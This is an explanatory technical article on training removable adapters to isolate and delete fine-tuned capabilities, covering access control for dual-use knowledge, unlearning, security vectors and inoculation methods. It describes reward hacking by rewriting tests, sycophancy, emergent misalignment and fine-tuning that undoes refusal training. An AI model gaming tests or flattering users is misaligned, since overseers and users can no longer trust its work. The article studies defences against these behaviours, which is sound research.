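# Isolating and removing fine-tuned capabilities by partitioning model parameters

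## What it means to keep a capability in separate parameters

A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training spreads each thing learned across many parameters and mixes it with everything else, so nobody can pick out the parameters that hold virology, for example, and delete only those. One family of methods avoids this problem by adding new parameters to a language model and arranging the training so that one particular capability ends up in them. The developer can later switch off or delete those parameters. If this works, the model loses that capability and keeps the rest.

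Developers have two different uses for such a removable part. One is to restrict dual-use knowledge to some users. Making vaccines and making biological weapons draw on overlapping knowledge, as do defending and attacking a computer system. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, want developers to offer such abilities only where there is a legitimate need. Developers could do this by filtering the data, training one model with the virology papers and another without them, but five different combinations of permitted knowledge would then take five training runs. With removable parameters, a single model could serve everybody, with the virology part on for a vaccine laboratory and off for the public.

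The other use is to learn a task from data that also teaches something unwanted. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, work on reward hacking, where a model earns a high score by defeating the purpose of the task, for instance by rewriting the test that its program has to pass. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe a case where the same examples teach both wanted and unwanted behavior. They translated the answers in a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports into French. Fine-tuning on this dataset teaches a model to answer in French, as intended, but also makes it broadly harmful on unrelated subjects. Filtering out the bad advice doesn't help, because it would also remove the French answers.

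In the virology case, the removable part has to be good at virology because some users will get it. In the reward-hacking case, nobody wants that part, so the developer discards it for everyone.

### How training changes a network

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and most of its computation is multiplying vectors by matrices. The entries of those matrices are called weights, and they make up nearly all the model's parameters. Computing a prediction from the input text is called a forward pass.

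Training compares the prediction with the token that really came next and computes a loss, a number that is large when the model gave that token a low probability. The backward pass then works from the loss back towards the input and computes a gradient for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The gradient update moves the weight a small step the other way,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

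where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The forward pass fixes what the model outputs on an example, and the backward pass fixes what changes because of it. It's possible to interfere with one and leave the other alone. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by masking gradients according to the type of data, so that each type updates only chosen parameters while the forward pass stays as it was.

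Pretraining runs this procedure over a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the total change is a list with one number per weight, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion numbers (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). Anything the model learned from fine-tuning is somewhere in that list. Researchers have tried to find and remove the responsible neurons afterwards, but models treated this way can relearn the missing concept very quickly. Cloud and colleagues suspect that the exact sub-network for a task is very hard to identify after training.

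Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which are stacks of blocks whose main parts are attention and a feed-forward network. The attention part moves information between tokens and has four weight matrices, which produce queries, keys, values and an output. The feed-forward part, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), handles each token's vector separately. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) describes a plain version that multiplies the vector by one matrix, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two multiplications are the outputs of hidden neurons, and there are typically four times as many neurons as entries in the vector. Each neuron has input weights, which determine what it responds to, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the result.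 Both parts of the block add their output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so an easy way to attach a new component is to have it add its own output too.

### Two kinds of adapter

An adapter is a small set of new trainable parameters attached to a pretrained network, the base model, whose weights normally stay frozen. Houlsby and colleagues introduced the version for Transformers in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), as narrow extra layers inserted into the network. They wanted to save storage, since a few million new parameters per task take much less space than another copy of the model. *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library of that name, describes modularity, alongside parameter efficiency, as a defining property of adapter methods, and modularity is the property that matters for removing a capability.

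LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is an adapter for a single weight matrix W. Hu and colleagues leave W frozen and add the product of two thin matrices, so that an input x gives

h = Wx + BAx.

If W is d by k, then A is r by k and B is d by r, where the rank r is a small number. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B turns them into a change in the output. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 4096 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the original. But BA can respond to only 16 directions in the input and change the output along only 16 directions.

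B starts at zero, so attaching a new LoRA changes nothing until training begins. Since BA has the same shape as W, a developer can add it to W for deployment and later subtract it to get W back. If a single adapter was the only thing trained, deleting it restores the base model exactly.

An MLP adapter is a handful of extra hidden neurons that run in parallel with a block's feed-forward part. They have their own input weights and their own output weights, and their result joins the sum. Ward and colleagues use one in the form

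g(x) = W_down( SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x ),

where SiLU is a smooth relative of the replace-negatives-with-zero rule and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. It copies the feed-forward design of the models they train, in which every neuron has two sets of input weights (gate and up) and one set of output weights (down). At a vector length of 4096 that makes 12,288 weights per neuron. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 blocks, they give each adapter 64 neurons per block, which comes to 28.3 million parameters; two such adapters add about 0.7% to the model. Here too the output weights start at zero, and a developer who wants the adapter gone can set them back to zero.

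He et al. show that LoRA and MLP adapters are closely related. Both project the input down to a smaller dimension and back up, but LoRA has no nonlinear step in between. Two LoRAs on the same matrix therefore add up to a single matrix, W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, whereas two MLP adapters keep their hidden neurons separate.

### Active, frozen, inactive

Suppose a model has two adapters, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. The developer will keep the retain adapter at deployment and plans to ablate the forget adapter, which means deleting it or setting its contribution to zero. The loss over a training batch is the sum of the losses on each example, so the developer can choose what each adapter does separately for each example.

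| State of an adapter on one example | Adds to the output? | Changes afterwards? | What the other adapter learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active and updated | Yes | Yes | A share of what the example teaches |
| Active and frozen | Yes | No | Whatever the frozen adapter does not already supply |
| Inactive | No | No | The same as if this adapter did not exist |

*SLIM* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the LoRA term by a switch R, giving W + R·BA, where R is either 1 or 0. When R is 0, the adapter is inactive and only the base layer is left. An inactive adapter can't be updated by training, because it adds nothing to the output, so it doesn't affect the loss and its gradient is zero.

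In a toy example, the whole base model is one weight, w = 1, and each adapter is one number, r for retain and f for forget, both starting at 0. The output for an input x is (w + r + f)·x. The single training example has x = 1 and a target of 3, so r and f must sum to 2 to fit it.

- With both adapters active and updated, their gradients are equal and each ends at 1. Ablating f leaves an output of 2, so half of the learning survives the deletion.
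- With r frozen and f updated, f ends at 2. Ablating it brings the output back to 1, where it began.
- With f inactive and r updated, r ends at 2. Ablating f does nothing at all.
- If earlier training has already brought f to 2, and f is now active and frozen while r is updated, then the output is right from the start. The gradient is zero and r never moves. Ablating f again gives 1.

So the last schedule keeps the lesson out of r even though r could be updated throughout. Real adapters have millions of weights and real examples teach several things at once, so the separation is never this complete.

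Every method for keeping a capability in separate parameters schedules these states during training and then ablates those parameters. A developer can train one adapter on virology with no other adapter attached, or train an adapter on the unwanted trait first and then keep it active and frozen while another adapter learns the task. Gradient routing sets the states for each training example according to a label. Some methods refine this scheme, for example by turning an adapter partly down or doubling the size of some updates.

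### Removed, or only suppressed

A model that no longer answers questions about viruses may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it without revealing it. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning in language models by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts existing methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression. Removal is meant to eliminate the internal knowledge, while suppression restricts the output even though the model may still encode the knowledge. Refusal training and output filters are both forms of suppression. Post-hoc unlearning, which is further training intended to take out an existing capability, is often meant as removal but frequently amounts to suppression. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% of the accuracy from before unlearning on knowledge learned in pretraining.

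Ren and colleagues define the ideal result of removal as the output distribution of a model retrained from scratch without the data in question. This standard is useful, but it compares only outputs, so a model that retains the knowledge but doesn't reveal it in its outputs could also meet it. Researchers therefore also fine-tune the model a little on the removed subject and measure how much of the knowledge returns. As Roland and colleagues note, a model that never had the knowledge will also learn some of it, given enough examples. A fair test therefore compares how fast the ablated model relearns the subject with how fast a model trained on filtered data learns it.

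Adapters have a good claim to removal by this standard, but ablation removes only what the adapter learned. If the base model learned virology during pretraining, it will retain that knowledge after every adapter is removed. And if the retain adapter was trainable while the forget adapter was being trained, some of the capability may remain in the retain adapter after ablation, as in the first line of the toy case.

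These methods also try to remove more than the word "capability" covers. Roland and colleagues use it informally for the ability to perform a particular type of task. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter philosophical account, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities perform differently on tasks, in predictable ways, because their propensities differ.

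Virology is a capability, while reward hacking is mostly a propensity, since a model that can write a software test can also write one that always passes. Training adds the habit of doing so. Riché and colleagues call both kinds traits. Their examples include sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user) and writing in a letter-shifting cipher, which the model could not do on request before training.

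The expected effect of deleting an adapter depends on whether it holds a skill or a habit. If it holds the ability to write in a cipher, deleting it should leave a model that cannot do so, and the most informative test is to fine-tune the model and see how fast the skill returns. If it holds a habit of cheating on tests, the model should seldom cheat afterward, though it still knows how. The most informative test is then how often the model cheats, both when the prompt doesn't mention cheating and when the prompt invites it.

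## A removable adapter for each capability

The surest way to keep a restricted subject out of a set of parameters is never to train those parameters on it. The developer trains the base model on data that excludes the subject, freezes it, trains a LoRA on the subject, and loads that LoRA only for users with permission. Roland and colleagues call this recipe FT-LoRA and compare it with their own method, which builds modules into the model during pretraining. They report nearly all the settings, so their version is a good one to follow.

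### The recipe

The data is first sorted into a general, or "core", part and a restricted part. The core part has about 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The restricted part has four sets of about 40 million tokens each: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stands in for a company's private codebase. Each dataset gets a single label, so nobody has to judge individual documents. The core papers went through the same file conversion as the restricted ones, because otherwise an adapter could look good at cybersecurity just by learning how a scientific paper is laid out.

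Training and use then go like this:

1. Train a model of 800 million parameters on the core data only.
2. Freeze all of its weights.
3. Attach a new LoRA for one restricted subject, with no other adapter present. Train it on batches from that subject mixed with an equal number of core batches.
4. Go back to the bare frozen base and repeat step 3 for the next subject.
5. At inference, activate the LoRAs that the user has permission for and leave the others inactive.

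Mixing old data into later training is called rehearsal. Freezing the base preserves its weights, but the adapter can still worsen the model's output on general text while it is on, and rehearsal protects against this. An adapter trained only on virology papers gets no penalty for making every sentence sound like a virology paper. Adding batches of core data supplies that penalty. As the share of core data rises, the model gets better at general text and worse at the restricted subject.

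Each subject's LoRA in this recipe is large, with 49.2 million parameters, or about 6% of the model. It adapts the two weight matrices in each block's feed-forward part, but not the attention matrices. Each weight matrix is 1600 by 6400, so at rank 128 its thin matrices A and B have 128 × (1600 + 6400) = 1,024,000 weights between them, and there are two such pairs in each of the 24 blocks. Roland and colleagues chose this size to match the modules in their own method. They also shortened the training so that the base and all four LoRAs together used as much compute as one ordinary run on all the data.

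A user with permission for two subjects gets both LoRAs, and the model adds their outputs together. The model is then usually worse at each subject than it would be with only that subject's LoRA.

### Why deletion is exact

Removing BA, or setting either A or B to zero, makes an adapted layer compute Wx, with the same W it had before the adapter was added. No other layer has changed, so the model is identical to the base model on every input, and no benchmark is needed to confirm this.

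"Exact" deletion is hard to define. Abdullah X (2025) points out in *Unlearning at Scale* that "the model trained without these examples" could describe more than one model, because the result of training depends on the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning-rate schedule and even the order in which the hardware adds numbers. X's method records all of this during the original run, then replays the run from a saved checkpoint with the deleted examples at zero weight. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the replay matched a separately executed reference run in all 2,775,208,960 stored values. Deleting a whole adapter requires no such recording or replay, because the developer still has the model that was never trained on the data.

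Being able to remove an adapter is a drawback when the adapter is there to suppress knowledge. *BLADE* (2026) trains LoRAs to make a model forget material it already knows, and lists as a practical benefit that disabling the adapters leaves the original model intact. This helps with debugging, but it also means that anyone who can remove the adapters can recover the forgotten material.

Deleting an adapter removes a capability only if the base model never had it and if W and any other active adapter stayed frozen throughout training. If the developer lets W train on virology alongside A and B, W becomes W + ΔW, and deleting BA leaves behind ΔW, which contains some of the virology knowledge.

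The adapter must also still be separate from the base weights. Someone who has only the merged matrix W + BA can't recover W from it, because infinitely many pairs of matrices have that sum. A developer who kept A and B can subtract BA, but this may leave rounding errors in the low-precision arithmetic that large models use, so keeping a clean copy of W is safer.

Finally, nothing else in the system should depend on the restricted data. This requirement is easy to forget because a deployed system often includes a component that chooses which adapter to use, and that component may itself have been trained on the restricted data.

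### What the base already knew

A developer can check most of these conditions by looking at files and training logs, but has to run an experiment to find out whether the base model already had the capability.

Suppose a developer downloads an open model and trains a virology LoRA on it. The model was pretrained on a large part of the web, so fine-tuning may raise its virology score mostly by getting it to use information from pretraining, for example by training it to answer in the format of the test. Deleting the LoRA then returns the score to its original level, which could be quite high.

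In *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several Llama models on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers, and tested them before and after. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects on which guessing scores 25%, Llama2-7B scored 41.3% as downloaded and 43.6% with their adapters. Removing every adapter would therefore leave 16.3 of the 18.6 points above chance. Llama3-8B's score fell from 62.2% to 59.6% with the adapters, so removing them would improve it. These results don't count against the method, which aims to remove the influence of particular examples, but adapters like these would be useless for withholding academic knowledge.

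Training the base on filtered data, as in the recipe, avoids most of the problem, but general text still teaches some things that help with the restricted subject. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues withheld all stories about a deadline from one model. It still predicted such stories as well as a model trained on the full dataset did 65% of the way through training. The researchers suspect that most of this ability comes from generic language structure, and that the effect matters less in larger models, where more of the improvement on a subject depends on training on text about it.

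High loss on restricted text is therefore weak evidence in either direction. Fine-tuning the base model without an adapter on a little of the restricted data is more informative. Roland and colleagues use 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 1.3% of the training data for the subject's adapter, and allow up to 200 passes over them. If that small sample brings the base model close to the level it reaches with the full adapter, the adapter was mostly drawing out an ability the base model already had, and deleting the adapter will leave that ability in place. If the base model stays far behind, the adapter holds something the sample couldn't supply. The developer can run this test before training any adapters, which seems to me the sensible time.

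*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls rigid partitioning of parameters impractical, arguing that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate cleanly from shared general abilities without degrading the model. The concern about separation is reasonable, and Roland and colleagues concede that clean separation may be impossible when two capabilities overlap heavily. But deleting an adapter can't degrade a frozen base, because the base weights never changed. Overlap instead makes the removal incomplete, because whatever virology shares with ordinary biology stays in the base. The paper proposes adjusting the model's internal activations according to the user's permissions, without any training, so all the knowledge stays in the weights.

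### One adapter for each access group

Companies have a more mundane version of the dual-use problem. A cardiologist and a finance officer at the same hospital may both ask what an average cardiac visit costs, but only the cardiologist may see patient records. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to motivate a system with one LoRA for each access group, all on the same frozen base model.

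In their experiments, they treated each of 21 websites, including Wired, NPR and Booking.com, as an access group. The sites had 1,064,304 pages in total. They trained a rank-64 LoRA on each site, making ten passes over its pages, and repeated this on four base models of about 7 billion parameters. A separate retriever turns the query into a vector, compares it with the typical vectors for each site, and ranks the adapters by fit. The system then excludes any adapter the user has no permission for and applies the highest-ranked one that remains.

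The test was to give the model the first half of a page and measure its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Base model | The page's own adapter | Retriever chooses, all adapters allowed | Retriever chooses, own adapter barred | Own adapter, retrained without the page |
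|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 16.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 68.0 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 15.2 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 1.9 | 28.2 | 15.4 |

A perplexity of 1.4 is close to recitation, so the adapters had memorized the pages they were trained on. The results clearly show that removing an adapter also removes the text it memorized, which is what a company wants for confidential documents.

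The results are less clear about knowledge. When the system bars the right adapter, it applies a wrong one, which can itself worsen the model's predictions. Gemma's perplexity was 68 without access and 25.8 after the purge, which suggests that this happened. Fleshman and colleagues don't report the base models' perplexity with no adapter, which would separate the harm done by a wrong adapter from the effect of losing the right one. That figure would also show how much these general-purpose models already knew about the 21 sites, which are on the public web.

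The retriever also keeps a trace of a deleted group after a purge, because Fleshman and colleagues built it using sample pages from every group. Refitting it removes the trace and takes little compute. Still, in *SEQR*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) consider any router trained across separate data stores unacceptable under strict security, because an attacker with access to the router might extract information about the data.

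Their replacement needs no router training. All the adapters share one random, frozen matrix A, and each access group trains only its own B. For an input x, the system picks the adapter whose output vector BᵢAx is longest, after putting the lengths on a common scale using an average and a spread computed from each adapter's own training data. Computing the lengths directly would be slow, so each Bᵢ is factored into QᵢRᵢ, where Qᵢ doesn't change lengths and Rᵢ is a small r by r matrix. Then ‖BᵢAx‖ = ‖RᵢAx‖, which for 1,000 adapters of rank 8 on a layer 4096 wide cuts the computation from 66 million operations to 64,000. Average accuracy on ten language tasks was nearly the same as with a separately trained A for each adapter. Because A is never trained on any data, removing a group's capability only requires deleting its Bᵢ and its two scaling numbers.

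Several other groups have built on the same plan. *AC-LoRA* keeps a LoRA for each permissioned dataset, along with vectors computed from the dataset's documents, and selects adapters by their similarity to the query and by the user's permissions. Removing a dataset therefore requires deleting its vectors as well as its LoRA. *PermDoRA* (2026) trains an adapter for each domain and can merge the ones a given role may use. If the role later loses access to one of those domains, the developer has to rebuild the merged adapter from the remaining ones. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) tries to define precisely what it means for a model fine-tuned on an organization's separate data stores to respect the organization's access rules.

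*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) ties adapters to secret keys that the user puts in the prompt. A prompt with no valid key goes to a different adapter trained with a privacy defense, so the protection depends on how well that defense works. Anyone who steals a key can see whatever its owner could. An inactive adapter has at least one advantage over a defended one, because it contributes nothing to the model's output and so prompts can't extract anything from it.

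### What it costs to delete one source

If a company has ten data sources of equal size and training on each takes 10 GPU-hours, it could train one adapter on all of them or a separate adapter on each. Either way, training takes about 100 GPU-hours in total. Fleshman and colleagues found that each extra adapter adds only a slight overhead.

Suppose the license for one source expires. With ten adapters, the company deletes one file and does no training. With a single adapter, it has to retrain from scratch on the other nine sources, which takes 90 hours. If a customer asks the company to remove one document, retraining the affected adapter takes 10 hours with ten adapters, compared with 100 hours with a single adapter.

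The advantage shrinks when requests are scattered. If ten documents must be removed at once and each is equally likely to be in any source, the expected number of affected adapters is 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5, so retraining takes about 65 hours. With thirty documents it takes about 96. Replay in X has the same limit, since widely dispersed requests force the developer to repeat nearly the whole run. The worst case is a document in the general data. The base was trained on it, and rehearsal may have included it in every adapter's training too, so everything has to be retrained.

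Fleshman and colleagues put the saving from retraining one adapter at up to 80-fold, but this depends on the size of the group. By page count, their smallest site is 1% of the data and their largest is 8%, so the saving for the largest would be nearer 12-fold.

Chowdhury and colleagues wanted to avoid retraining after each deletion request, because retraining can require taking a system out of service. Their method, S3T, improves on an older scheme called SISA, which splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. SISA trains each model on one slice of its shard at a time and saves a checkpoint after each slice. To delete data, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint before the affected slice and retrains from there.

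S3T replaces the checkpoints with LoRAs in different layers of one model. It trains the LoRA in the last layer on slice 1, then freezes it and trains the one in the layer below on slices 1 and 2, and so on down the network. With four slices, deleting data from slice 3 requires switching off the third and fourth LoRAs, while the first two can stay because they were trained without slice 3. Deleting data from slice 1 requires switching off all four, since they were all trained on it.

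The remedy is to train several copies in advance, each with the slices in a different order. For four slices, the orders could be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last copy still has working LoRAs for slices 2, 3 and 4, so the system switches to that copy. It needs full retraining only when no copy in any shard has a usable LoRA left.

If requests hit slices at random and the company never retrains in between, SISA with 5 shards of 4 slices fails once requests have hit the first slice of all five shards. With 20 slices in total, that takes 20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 46 requests on average. Chowdhury and colleagues saw it fail after about 40. With the four rotated copies, requests have to hit all 20 slices, which takes about 72 by the same calculation. For m shards, L slices and B copies, they prove that the expected number of requests grows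 as mL·log(m·min(B, L)), compared with mL·log m for SISA. Adding copies beyond the number of slices therefore doesn't postpone full retraining any further, though it does improve the odds that a good model remains in the meantime.

In a larger setup, with 5 shards of 32 slices and 8 copies, S3T handled 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA. Over 1,000 requests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labeled images, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to make the deletions, and retraining after every request took 25 times as long. However, the company must train all the extra copies beforehand, and the model gets weaker as its LoRAs are switched off. The deletion tests used image classifiers. For language models, Chowdhury and colleagues showed that training in slices gives about the same benchmark scores as ordinary fine-tuning, but those scores are so close to the untouched base model's that it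 is hard to tell how much a deletion would reduce performance.

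## A frozen adapter that carries the unwanted trait during training

One adapter per subject works when the developer can sort the data by subject first. In the French dataset from Riché and colleagues, every answer teaches both French and reckless advice, so no sorting can separate them. The developer can instead train an adapter on the unwanted trait beforehand, using other data, and leave it attached while the model learns the task. The procedure has three steps:

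1. Train an adapter on examples that show the unwanted trait without the wanted one, such as harmful advice in English.
2. Freeze that adapter, keep it active, and fine-tune other parameters on the task data. These can be the base model's own weights or a new adapter.
3. Discard the frozen adapter and deploy the rest.

In the toy model with one retain weight r and one forget weight f, this corresponds to the schedule in which f already supplied the missing 2 and r never moved.

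### Why the other parameters learn less

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and turns the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If t is the token that really comes next, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

Differentiating with respect to the target token's own logit gives

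∂L/∂z_t = p_t − 1,

and for every other token j the gradient is p_j.

Suppose the model gives a harmful answer's next word a probability of 0.05. The gradient on that word's logit is −0.95, a strong push to make the word more likely. If the frozen adapter raises the probability to 0.98, the gradient is −0.02, which is 47.5 times smaller. The other tokens now share a probability of only 0.02, so their gradients are small too. By the chain rule, the gradient for any weight θ in the network is

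∂L/∂θ = Σ_j (∂L/∂z_j) · (∂z_j/∂θ),

so when all the logit gradients are close to zero, the example has little effect on any trainable weight. Gradient routing benefits from a similar effect, called absorption, when some examples have no label.

The French answers still have something to teach. Let F be the set of French words that could come next. The probability of the target word t is P(F) × P(t | F), so its loss splits in two:

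L = −log P(F) − log P(t | F).

An adapter trained on harmful English advice barely raises P(F), so the first term stays large and the trainable weights learn French. If the harmfulness carries over from English to French, the adapter raises P(t | F) where the advice is reckless, and the second term shrinks. Otherwise, the second term stays large and the trainable weights learn the recklessness too. If the adapter also supplies some of the wanted trait, the trainable weights learn less of that trait.

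### Security vectors

The method goes back to *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). When companies let customers fine-tune a chat model on their own data, a handful of harmful examples can undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. To prevent this, the researchers trained a "security vector", a LoRA, on 100 harmful questions and answers. They attached it, frozen, to Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned the model's own weights on up to 1,000 other harmful examples.

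Because those weights move during fine-tuning, a LoRA fitted to the original weights might stop producing harmful answers partway through. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained it with a min-min objective:

min over θ of E[ min over θ_s of L(f(X; θ, θ_s), Y) ],

where θ is the base model's weights, θ_s is the security vector, and X and Y are harmful questions and answers. Both minimizations lower the same loss. For every step on θ, the training takes several steps on θ_s, so the security vector also learns to fit weights that harmful data has already shifted.

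GPT-3.5 then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to three sets of harmful questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The harmful rates below are the share of answers scored 5, averaged over the three sets. The math scores are the percentage of grade-school problems answered correctly.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful rate, ordinary | Harmful rate, with security vector | Math, ordinary | Math, with security vector |
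|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 22.2 | – |
| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% | 21.5 | 22.7 |
| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% | 19.6 | 20.5 |
| 10 examples of total obedience | 60% | 0% | 21.2 | 22.4 |
| Invented profiles and 1,000 harmful examples | 54% | 0% | 19.0 | 19.9 |

The average harmfulness score after training on 1,000 harmful examples was 4.09 with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.06 with the security vector, compared with 1.02 for the original model. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed within about half a point of the original. The model could still learn other tasks, such as memorizing the details of 100 invented people and reciting them in a fixed format, which it did without errors (last row of the table). The obedience examples contain nothing harmful, but they train the model to call itself an absolutely obedient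 agent. When trained on them with the security vector attached, the model called itself that but still refused to explain shoplifting.

Fine-tuning on only harmful examples is a hard test of the gradient argument because Zhou and colleagues used an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. Gradients that are small on every example can therefore still produce sizable steps. In a mixed dataset, the wanted trait produces larger gradients, so the unwanted trait accounts for only a small share of each step.

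The security vector didn't prevent the loss in mathematical reasoning, which grew with the number of harmful examples whether or not the vector was attached. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned something else from the harmful answers that hurts reasoning, or that long training caused the loss. They trained for more passes when the vector was attached, so the two columns of math scores reflect different amounts of training.

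The protection also weakened when fine-tuning used five times the learning rate used to make the security vector, though harmfulness stayed well below that of ordinary fine-tuning. A new security vector made at the higher rate restored the protection. These tests used only 20 harmful questions. All the main results come from a single model, and the security vector's training examples, the harmful fine-tuning examples and one of the three test sets came from the same collection. A developer who doesn't know exactly what is wrong with the task data would need an adapter that works on data from other sources.

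### Inducing the trait with a prompt or a vector

An instruction can also raise the probability of an unwanted answer during training. In inoculation prompting, the developer puts the same request for the unwanted trait before every training example, for instance by calling the model a malicious assistant, and leaves it out at deployment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed this at about the same time, in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*.

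Inoculation prompting needs no extra training run, and developers already use it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found it cut the broader misbehavior that follows from reward hacking by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's production training, and that the company has begun using it for Claude. It may be less effective against reward hacking itself. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues in which it gave only partial protection.

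Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt brings out the behavior before training, the better it suppresses the behavior afterward. This follows from the gradient argument, since a prompt that raises the target's probability from 0.05 to only 0.30 shrinks the gradient from −0.95 to −0.70, leaving most of it in place. If the model refuses to show the trait, or can't, no prompt will raise the probability much.

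Preventative steering, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025, changes the model's internal vectors directly. The developer averages the vectors while the model shows the trait, then while it shows the opposite, and subtracts the second average from the first to get v. During fine-tuning, every token's vector h at one chosen layer becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. The developer stops adding v at deployment. The added αv is the same for every token, whereas an adapter's contribution depends on its input.

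In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on three models fine-tuned on data full of sycophancy or hallucination (invented facts). Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the trait at rates of 89 to 100%. At the highest steering strength tested, the sycophancy rate was still 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B, and the hallucination rate was 70% or more in all three.

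Steering against hallucination changed the models' response to harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. The success rate of attacks meant to elicit harmful answers fell from 61% to 22% in Llama and from 72% to 4% in the smaller Qwen model. Steering against sycophancy had small effects that differed between models and benchmarks, and in Llama the success rate of the same attacks rose from 8% to 12%. Each result comes from a single run, but they show that what a developer adds during training can affect the learning of traits it was not meant to change. The same could be true of a frozen adapter.

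### Inoculation adapters

Riché and colleagues, who also compared all these methods, keep the base model frozen and train two LoRAs in turn. They always train the first, which they call an inoculation adapter, on text from a different source than the task data, and freeze it before training the second on the task. For the French dataset, they had another model rewrite 5,000 ordinary chat answers to be egregiously harmful and trained the inoculation adapter on those. They then trained the second LoRA on the reckless sports advice in French and discarded the inoculation adapter. When asked 48 unrelated questions ten times each, the resulting model gave fewer harmful answers than one trained with inoculation prompting, and it had learned about as much French.

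Harmfulness of this kind, which spreads from narrow training to unrelated subjects, is called emergent misalignment. It is the unwanted trait in four of the nine setups that Riché and colleagues tested, which cover five model families.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Citing academic sources | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
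| OLMo-2-32B | Technical terminology | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Writing in capitals |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Qwen3-32B | Promoting products | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Llama-3.1-70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Writing in capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma-2-27B, without instruction training | Writing in capitals | Sycophancy |

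To average results across the setups, Riché and colleagues rescaled the scores for both traits so that 0 is the model's score before fine-tuning. For the wanted trait, 1 is the score of a model fine-tuned on a clean version of the data. For the unwanted trait, 1 is the score of a model fine-tuned on the mixed data with no protection. A perfect method would score 1 on the wanted trait and 0 on the unwanted one.

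No method was best at both suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one. The plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Removing the unwanted trait's directions from the model's internal vectors during training did worse on average, as did penalizing the model for departing from the base model's output on neutral text.

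The confidence intervals on these averages are wide because there are only nine setups and their results differ a lot. Riché and colleagues say the size of the advantage over the best older methods remains uncertain. In the four emergent-misalignment setups, they treat the 480 answers as independent even though these are ten answers to each of 48 questions, so the intervals for those individual setups are probably too narrow. The comparison in those setups is a little unfair to the inoculation adapter, because its first version was compared with the best of three versions each of prompting and steering. Ward and colleagues also use an inoculation adapter as a baseline, on a 32-billion-parameter model.

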